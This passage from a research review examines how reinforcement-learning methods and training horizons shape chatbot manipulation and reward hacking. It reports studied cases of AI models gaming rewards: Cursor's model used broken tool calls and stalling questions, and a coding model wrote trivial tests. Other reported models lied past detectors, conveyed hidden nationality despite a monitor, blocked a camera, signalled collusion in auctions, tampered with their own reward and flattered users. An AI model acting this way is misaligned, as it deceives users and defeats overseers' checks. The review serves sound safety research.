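Meta took a more cautious approach with the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these models, which the company built to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% in depth and 8.8% in breadth.

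The main reward came from annotators' judgements of how engaging the replies were. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users do, such as whether they continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs up, and only to select examples for rejection fine-tuning. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their reasons for treating the methods differently were practical, and they do not claim that either method is safer.

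Each generation went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the rise in engagement cannot be attributed to any one of them. Engagement is also a poor measure of manipulation, for the same reason as at Chai.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. The system turns these reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

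The model also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The system at first discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. This resembles Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, which kept asking for details after the tool had failed. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less.

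Cursor removed both tricks by correcting what it rewarded, without changing the optimiser. Jackson and colleagues do not name their algorithm, but they train on data from the current model, or a nearly current one, and argue that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. They publish no comparison to support this. Their argument seems to conflict with the suspicion that fresh samples made PPO more harmful than DPO on the shopping task, but both could be true, because fresh samples can expose a trick that has stopped working and can also refine one that still works.

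These tricks mostly exploited gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward, and didn't depend on any weakness in the users. Programmers are also relatively hard to fool because they soon find out whether the code runs, so their reactions are closer to the delayed feedback in Liang and colleagues' experiment than to a heart or a thumbs up.

### Flattery for everyone and manipulation for a few

None of these cases shows a model picking out the users who are easiest to exploit, as the therapy chatbot did when 2% of its simulated users were gameable. The reading model persuaded its evaluators with false evidence, but it had no information about who would read its arguments, so it could not have adapted to them. GPT-4o became more flattering in its default personality. Meta AI grew more affectionate, and although hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, that is a difference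 between topics rather than users.

A model can do that only if it has clues to the kind of user it is answering and if different kinds of users reward different answers. Commercial chatbots may well meet the first condition, because their users write at length about themselves and a memory feature can carry that information into later conversations. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, but that it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

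Some evidence supports the second condition. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, which a few users later regretted.

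Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential.

This suggests that real users' thumbs ratings can reward harmful answers, perhaps most often where people are vulnerable. But the comparison is between different conversations, and someone who asks for help with a love letter may give more praise than someone whose code won't run, whatever the assistant replies. Finding out what the ratings reward would require comparing different replies to the same message. Sharma and colleagues did this with invented prompts and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes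 scored the reply with more disempowerment potential higher, and it did not reliably discourage such replies.

They did not train a chatbot on the thumbs ratings, so their study leaves open whether a chatbot trained on real ratings, by any method, would learn to single out vulnerable users. A developer could find out by training two versions, one with a reward based on thumbs ratings and one without, and comparing their replies to messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison using their two versions of Mateo, the restaurant owner. If the developer repeated the test with a second optimisation method, the results would also show whether the method affects who gets the worse advice.

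## When the training horizon decides whether influencing the user pays

In most of the cases so far, manipulation earns approval immediately, as when the customer believes he has a ticket and presses thumbs up. Other manipulation loses approval at first and gains it only after changing the user's mood, beliefs or choices. For example, a companion chatbot could give a reply that makes a user doubt his friends. He may dislike the reply, but if he grows distant from his friends, he will be more grateful for the chatbot's company later. Training encourages the reply only if it credits the reply with that later gratitude, so two methods that learn from the same ratings can produce opposite behaviour.

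### One step of credit or two

If $r_t$ is the user's rating at turn $t$, a method with horizon $H$ gives the reply at that turn the credit

$$C_t=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later ratings. With $H=1$, only the reply's own rating counts. The invented examples below compare $H=1$ with $H=2$, without discounting. The chatbot starts out manipulating 10% of the time, and the last two columns show how often it does so after KL-penalised training at $\beta=0.1$.

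| Manipulative reply | Ratings if the chatbot is honest | Ratings if it manipulates | Manipulation after training, $H=1$ | Manipulation after training, $H=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the user doubt his friends | 0.7, then 0.6 | 0.5, then 0.95 | 1.5% | 33% |
| Flatters him, and the conversation ends | 0.5 | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| Falsely confirms a booking, and he soon finds out | 0.3, then 0.7 | 0.8, then 0.1 | 94% | 4% |

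Making the user doubt his friends scores 0.2 lower than the alternative on the first rating, but 0.15 higher on the sum of the two. Stronger optimisation widens the difference between the horizons. At $\beta=0.05$, this manipulation falls to 0.2% when training counts only the first rating and rises to 69% when it counts both. If training discounts the second rating by a factor $\gamma$, manipulation still scores higher overall as long as $\gamma$ is above about 0.57.

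The length of the training horizon makes no difference to the flattery, because there is no later rating. A longer horizon does help with the false booking, because the customer's later anger then counts against the lie.

Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting resembles the example about friends, in that the chatbot's first reply gets credit for the user's mood after a risky act. Repeating the experiment with each reply credited only with its own rating would show how much of the harm came from the second turn.

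### Short-sighted learners that began to invest

A developer who worries about delayed manipulation could choose a short horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a short horizon keeps a learner from pursuing later rewards. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its users like, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They call the second incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

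One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. It stands in for delayed manipulation here, because the agent gives up reward now to change its future situation. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But an agent with $\gamma=0$, which counts only the present reward, should always defect, so the researchers treat frequent cooperation as a failure.

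In a second test, a model predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, guessing above 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. In the game, the ordinary learner was REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with $\gamma=0$. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side (10 to 1,000 in the game). Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner's own updates still ignored the future. Yet when populations were large and $T$ was small, the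 learners often failed, giving up present reward for future reward.

This happens partly because the outer loop has a longer horizon than the learners it selects. It compares them at the end of an interval, when their rewards already reflect earlier moves. But some populations failed even at $T=1$, where the interval is a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then relies on a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and so is now receiving the benefit. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −0.5, so selection on present reward alone favours the cooperator.

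Two control experiments support these explanations. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, maximising total reward over the last $T$ steps, agents cooperated only when $T$ was above 1. The other control used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. It had no outer loop and also used $\gamma=0$, but it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and this failure persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Q-learning always learned to defect, however, unless it was given a contrived start, with an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and a first state that rewarded the agent as if it had just cooperated.

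Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, a remedy that rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Each learner moves on before it can benefit from its own investment, and the next one benefits instead. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% with 10 learners and $T=1$.

They then simulated the news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training of 20 recommenders, selected for accuracy every ten steps, improved accuracy faster. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change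 than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did not help in this simulation.

The researchers built the environment so that the simulated users were bound to change, so the evidence is the difference between the two training procedures, and it comes from very small models. Companies that run chatbots can create a similar outer loop without meaning to. Suppose a company trains each version on ratings of single replies but keeps whichever version has the most users still active after thirty days. The company is then selecting for effects over a month, even though the training horizon is one reply. Choosing among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than Krueger and colleagues applied with 1,000 learners, but the effects can accumulate if each new version starts from the last winner.

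### An overseer's foresight in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, made short-sightedness into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

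$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode. MONA drops the sum over future rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. A model trained this way can still learn to make plans, but only plans whose usefulness the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues implement this by cutting each recorded episode into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, and running an ordinary policy-gradient update.

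The MONA paper uses causal diagrams to prove a result about what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state. Under MONA, they run only through the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a later deception but still has an incentive to mislead the overseer now.

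Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model:

- **Coding.** The model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which it has to run against its own tests. Another model rates whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem.
- **Loans.** The model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it on the basis of the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time.
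- **Camera.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push both in and collect two rewards.

In the coding and loan tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first step.

After about 500 training steps on the coding task, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough tests. The ten runs of each method showed this pattern. The setup was artificial in that the instructions told the model it was a bad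 programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In the loan task, a model that ignores nationality can score at most 0.4 on average, since it gains 1 point on 70% of decisions and loses 1 on the rest. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe English applicants' finances more gloomily than Welsh applicants'. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

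In the camera task, the agent blocked the camera more often as the training horizon grew. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. How short the horizon has to be therefore depends on how many steps cheating takes, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

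#### Approval that depends on what happens next

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action without seeing its results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the decision from the summary, then used the reward for that decision as the approval. The summaries again began to convey the applicant's nationality. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the real outcome and uses the final reward as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

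Some one-step methods for user feedback have a longer horizon built into their scores. Chai Research's best-of-N system chose one reply at a time, but one of its reward models was trained on whether users went on to send more messages. Its scores therefore reflected users' likely behaviour after the reply, which you couldn't tell from the number of turns in the training algorithm.

For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues criticise the delayed feedback in *RLHS*, where customers judged a chatbot after learning about their purchase. They think feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step manipulation, and that helping overseers judge each step better would be safer for future superhuman models. The delayed feedback clearly helped with the shopping chatbots. But a chatbot rated after the purchase could also learn to lower a customer's expectations beforehand, so that the customer is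 pleased with a worse product. The shopping task left little room for that strategy because each customer had a fixed requirement.

#### The price of short-sightedness

A model trained with MONA will normally earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise all of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would be unlikely to have approved it. If the approval is perfect, MONA can find the best possible policy, and if it reflects how well things would go under a human expert, MONA does at least as well as that expert. In practice, approval will be imperfect, and MONA will miss good strategies that nobody understands as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues judged in 2025 that the lower reward was probably not worth accepting for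 the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct their reward hacking.

Training without later rewards may not prevent long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model may learn to pursue goals within a conversation even if its training was short-sighted. They accept that MONA only removes the reward for multi-step tricks. A model could still use such tricks because of something it learned elsewhere, such as a character its developers gave it.

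When a chatbot learns from single ratings, the user is the overseer. Crediting a thumbs up only to the reply that received it is already close to MONA in form, and gives the chatbot no incentive to make users dependent on it for the sake of later ratings. But a user whose approval can be gamed approves of flattery, and Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA cannot cure sycophancy within a single answer.

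### Influence that pays within one turn

The user's own changes make short horizons less protective than they look. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which a person's state $\theta_t$, made up of such things as preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how he rates what a system does. The system can change that state. If each step counts as the person rates it at the time, the system maximises

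$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_0}(a_0)+R_{\theta_1}(a_1)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})\big]$$

where $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is the rating that the person, in state $\theta_t$, gives to the system's action $a_t$.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first but comes to love. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, while leaving him alone gives 0. Influencing Bob therefore gives a total reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two, and more than 0 over three or more. They also prove a more general version for cases where the system can permanently switch a person from one way of rating to another. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will make the switch once the horizon is long enough.

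A system with a horizon of one step would therefore not lead Bob into believing conspiracy theories. But if he already believed in them, it would keep feeding them to him, because each one gives an immediate reward of 100. A short horizon removes the incentive to turn users into conspiracy theorists, but it doesn't add an incentive to help those who already are.

With clickbait, by contrast, a longer horizon discourages influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards, so it is the best choice for a system that optimises only one step ahead and a bad one over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The false booking in the first table works the same way.

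The timing of the rating also matters. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that judges everything by the person's final state. Under that objective, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best choice even with a horizon of one step, because by the time he gives his rating he likes what the system did to him. They think the usual way of training on human preferences resembles this, since people judge an answer after reading it. One-step credit excludes only effects that come after the rating, and a chatbot's reply can flatter a user, frighten him or change his mind before he rates it.

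Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon removes every incentive for influence. Shortening the horizon also has a downside for users, because some influence is good for them. A client may rate a therapist's unwelcome advice poorly today and be grateful for it in a month. A training method that credits each action only with its immediate reward gives a model as little incentive to learn such advice as to learn delayed manipulation.

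### A different objective or a different algorithm?

Those who think the method does not matter can reasonably reply that maximising the next rating and maximising the sum of ten ratings are different objectives, so they can be expected to lead to different behaviour. If "method" means an algorithm for pursuing a given objective, the horizon is part of the objective, and these examples do not show that one algorithm produces more manipulation than another.

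The camera experiment supports this reply, because the agent's behaviour changed with the horizon but not with the algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent with value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state, and with PPO. Under both algorithms, the agent learned to block the camera with a full horizon and to push in a single box with MONA. Training with PPO and MONA even removed camera-blocking from a policy that always did it at the start.

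Even if we accept the reply, imperfect feedback alone does not explain manipulation, because the developer decides how many of the users' ratings count towards each of the model's replies. In the example about friends, the same ratings lead to manipulation 1.5% or 33% of the time, depending on that decision. Someone who took "method-agnostic" to mean that changes in training cannot help would overlook this, although changing how many ratings count would do nothing about lies and flattery that users reward immediately.

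Fixing the objective is also harder than the reply suggests. Krueger and colleagues did not change the rewards or the setting $\gamma=0$ when they added population-based training. Q-learning had no outer loop and the same stated objective as REINFORCE, but it sometimes settled on cooperation after the contrived start. So although the outer loop could be said to add its own objective, since it selects learners by their results, that does not explain the Q-learning result. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm helps to determine what a system will do, independently of the measure it is meant to improve.

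Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, likewise argue that understanding a system's incentives requires looking at the whole training set-up. They distinguish removing an incentive, for example by preventing the system from affecting people, from hiding it by training the system as if its outputs had no such effect. A short horizon hides the incentive rather than removing it, because the user's later ratings still depend on how the chatbot affects him. A new selection step or a label based on later behaviour can therefore bring the incentive back, even if nobody decides to reward manipulation.

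Algorithms can also differ in how well they exploit a long horizon. Williams and colleagues' ten-turn KTO runs were unstable and did not make the model significantly more harmful than shorter ones. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar failure in an environment they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was sure to value the item more in half of them. Over the full horizon, they could have profited by colluding, taking turns to win for a penny. During ordinary reinforcement learning they tried several ways of coordinating, including opening bids that secretly signalled how much they could pay, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always returned to bidding against each other. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and the simultaneous training of two agents made collusion harder to sustain.

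An experiment with language models could separate the effect of the training horizon from that of the algorithm. It would train the same chatbot with PPO and with repeated KTO, each at a horizon of one turn and of several, using simulated users who dislike a manipulative reply at first but reward its consequences later. If the chatbots trained with both algorithms manipulated users only at the longer horizon, and about equally often, the objective would explain the difference between horizons. If only one algorithm produced the delayed manipulation, the choice of algorithm would matter even with the ratings and the horizon fixed.

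## Exploration, group-relative training and limits on drift

Williams and colleagues predict that more powerful optimisers will manipulate more effectively, "especially with better exploration". Exploration is how a training method finds answers that the model does not usually give. One method may outperform another because it finds more of the rare answers that score well, or because it moves the model further towards those it has found, and experiments seldom separate these two effects.

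### Finding rare answers

Iterated KTO explores only by random sampling, and the first samples from Williams and colleagues' safety-trained model were mostly honest. The researchers suggest that KTO succeeded because it is good at detecting how small changes in ordinary replies raise the rating. The model could then reach an extreme reply gradually, without first having to produce one by chance.

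GRPO also samples at random, but it gives a rare success extra weight. If one answer in a group of $G$ scores 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the successful answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

That is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The larger group is also more likely to contain the rare answer. If a chatbot lies in 1% of its replies, a group of 8 has an 8% chance of including a lie and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

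Exploration matters for behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Ordinary sycophancy needs hardly any exploration, because it is common before preference training begins. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, even the versions with only pre-training gave up a correct answer under user pressure in 59% to 78% of cases.

Training a model on one kind of gaming can lead it to try a rarer kind. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on a curriculum of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with agreement with the user's politics. They used both expert iteration and PPO. They then tested the model on a final task, held out of training, in which it could interfere with its own reward. After the full curriculum, it interfered in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%). A model trained only to be helpful never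 did so in 100,000 attempts.

The serious behaviour remained very rare, but the change affects how likely an online method is to encounter an example it can reinforce. A round of 160 conversations would have a 20% chance of containing one at a rate of 0.14%, compared with less than 0.2% at a rate of one in 100,000.

### GRPO and DPO with the same labels

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the optimisation method can matter. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the records of an entertainment app show that it recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

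Cundy and Gleave's simulated raters prefer a lie to the truth unless they notice it, and an automatic lie detector alerts them to some of the lies. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers used these values to label one reply in each pair as preferred, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred replies. They then continued training with DPO on the pairs, or with GRPO and a reward model trained on the same pairs.

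When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies, the models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their replies. The models trained with DPO stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model trained with GRPO lied 8% of the time.

This is a hard test of exploration because lying earns less than telling the truth on average. If the detector catches 57% of lies, the average lie is worth $2\times0.43-0.57=0.29$ points, far less than the truth, so a model that lied indiscriminately would lose reward. Yet the GRPO model trained with such a detector lied in 93% of its replies, because it had learned to write lies that the detector misses. This is a real case of the pattern in the earlier example of clumsy and skilful flattery, where honest replies score higher on average but don't get the top scores.

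Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. With GRPO, the model generates several replies to each question and learns which score well, while with DPO it has to learn from one fixed pair what made the preferred reply better. The DPO models seem to have learned mainly how often preferred replies were lies. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, about a fifth of the preferred replies were lies, and the DPO model lied 15% of the time. DPO may have added little to what the model had already learned from the initial fine-tuning on preferred replies.

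This gap is much wider than the one between PPO and DPO on the shopping task. Almost any confident "yes" pleased the customer in that task, so the model could learn the behaviour from stored pairs. A method that can try out variations has a much larger advantage when only certain lies are rewarded.

Cundy and Gleave write that the difference is purely algorithmic, since both methods had the same information. That is fair, but "algorithm" here covers fresh samples, a separate reward model and possibly a different amount of optimisation. Changing the KL weight $\beta$ made no significant difference to DPO, so a badly chosen $\beta$ probably does not explain its lower rate of lying. Running DPO in rounds, as suggested for the shopping task, would show how much the fresh samples contributed. The reward model also mattered, since GRPO generally produced more deception when Cundy and Gleave gave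 it a more accurate one.

The experiment assumes that raters prefer lies they don't notice, and all the results come from one dataset. The results show that two methods can produce very different amounts of deception from the same labels, but they don't show that real users' ratings would lead to the same gap.

### GRPO with simulated users

No one appears to have published a GRPO replication of Williams and colleagues' experiment. The closest study is *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent. *RLVER* trained a chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users, with both PPO and GRPO. The chatbot was instructed to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, played the users, each with a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it updated an emotion score between 0 and 100.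 Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and the final score was the reward.

| Training | Emotion score, answering directly | Emotion score, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | not reported |
| PPO | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 72.0 |

PPO and GRPO both made the simulated users much happier. GRPO scored higher when the chatbot answered directly, but PPO scored higher when the chatbot reasoned first. Adding the reasoning step raised PPO's score by 17.5 points, which was more than any difference between the two algorithms. An optimiser's strength therefore depends on the set-up around it, so it is difficult to rank methods by strength in advance and then test whether the stronger one manipulates more.

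The study also provides indirect evidence about exploration. Wang and colleagues repeated the PPO training with more demanding users who revealed less of what they felt. After this training, the chatbot that answered directly reached only 19.8 on the original test. Chatbots trained with the easier users did better even when tested on the demanding ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reserved users probably gave the chatbot too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, a chatbot may also struggle to learn to manipulate users who are hard to please, at least when it starts from a weak model.

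The happier users were not necessarily well served. Praise became more frequent during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. On a scale from −5 for offering solutions to +5 for offering empathy, the chatbots that reasoned first ended at about +4 with both algorithms. A score that high could reflect good comfort for a distressed friend or flattery. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward resists hacking, and they show that the chatbot did not raise its score simply by writing more. They report no test of whether it agreed with false beliefs or encouraged bad plans.

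Their training loop could still help answer the main question. Ten-turn conversations had made Williams and colleagues' version of KTO unstable, but PPO and GRPO both learned from conversations of that length in this loop. Researchers could add the gameable therapy users to it and measure harm as well as emotion.

In the GRPO runs described earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did measure inappropriate agreement, though with an AI judge instead of users. The gap between runs whose grading instructions emphasised agreeable values and runs whose instructions suppressed them was still widening when training stopped. It was largest, at 6 points, for supportiveness, where the instructions penalised replies that challenged the user's position. But the runs did not compare GRPO with any other algorithm.

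### Which algorithm exploits a bad reward most

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three closely related online methods, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, on one deliberately bad reward. Their models answered questions about images and should have refused only the risky questions. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average for the others in its group but does not divide by the spread. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability. The table shows how many answers a judge model classed as reward hacking.

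| Method | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across model sizes | 48–53% across model sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across model sizes | 67–68% across model sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

In the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, which fits the prediction that better optimisers do more damage. But DAPO went from one of the worst methods to the best as the model grew, so the ranking also depends on model size.

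Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO is resistant because it divides by the spread of scores, which dilutes extreme rewards, and they recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. The arithmetic supports their explanation but not a general recommendation. In a group of eight with one refusal at 5 points and seven answers at −1, RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.6. If the refusal scored only 0.05 above the other answers, RLOO's advantage would be 0.05 and GRPO's would still be 2.6. In user feedback, the average preference for agreeable replies seems to be small, so GRPO could reinforce it more strongly than RLOO.

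*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is $r_i-\bar r$. Training with both methods on the same mildly flattery-prone ratings would directly test how much the division contributes.

The algorithm can also affect the form that gaming takes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a model trained using GRPO with a small KL weight learned to give very short answers to reasoning problems, sometimes with no reasoning. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO averages its loss within each answer, which favours brevity. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained with PPO instead gave long-winded answers and inserted high-scoring phrases into incoherent text. The two papers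 used different rewards, so the algorithms can explain only part of this contrast.

### What the KL penalty holds back

Limiting drift changes what a method learns from the same feedback. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO models trained at $\beta$ below 0.05 told undetected lies in about 90% of their replies. At the lowest setting, 0.001, the replies also degenerated into a single formula. Lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose, because the stronger penalty held the models closer to a reference model that was mostly honest.

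The KL penalty is much less effective against behaviour that is already common. Raising a lie from 1% to 50% of answers adds 1.6 units of KL divergence, while raising flattery from 30% to 60% adds only 0.19. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty at Meta, and their model still learned to say goodbye too often. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes GRPO training meant to reduce sycophancy, in which the final version steadily gained reward while its KL divergence stayed close to zero. Another model might learn to flatter more with similarly little drift, so a tight limit may not prevent it.

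### The chi-squared alternative

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces the KL penalty in preference training with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to turn a rare answer into a common one. If the penalty is $\frac{\beta}{2}D_{\chi^2}$, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by

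$$\max\!\left(0,\;1+\frac{r(x,y)-b}{\beta}\right)$$

where $b$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table compares the two on invented cases. The KL weight is 0.1, and the chi-squared weight is 0.046, chosen so that both penalties allow the same amount of flattery in the first row.

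| Behaviour | Rate before training | Score advantage over honesty | Rate with KL penalty | Rate with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 10% | 0.3 | 69% | 69% |
| Occasional lie | 1% | 1 | 99.6% | 23% |
| Very rare lie | 1 in a million | 1 | 2.2% | 0.002% |

This penalty is meant to guard against errors in the learned reward. If a reward model's typical error on the starting model's answers is $\varepsilon$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on the new policy's answers is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% can make the error five times as large, and raising it from one in a million to 50% can make the error 500 times as large. A chi-squared penalty limits this possible error. *Correcting the Mythos* also shows that too small a weight on the penalty allows over-optimisation, while too large a weight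 keeps the policy away from better answers.

The penalty offers no such protection when the raters themselves prefer a lie. It then suppresses the lie only if the lie is rare to begin with, and it would suppress an equally rare good answer just as much. The figures in the table's last row would be the same if the "very rare lie" were instead a reply that admits the failure and finds the customer another flight.

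### Penalising where a conversation leads

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalties compare only the actions chosen in each situation. The two approaches are equivalent for single replies to a fixed set of prompts. In a longer conversation, a slight change in an early reply could lead many users into a state of mind that the starting model rarely produced, and an occupancy penalty would also count the change in how often those later situations arise.

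The paper assumes that the measured reward has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. It calls the result reward hacking if optimising the measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. With both gains in standard deviations, the guarantee can be written as

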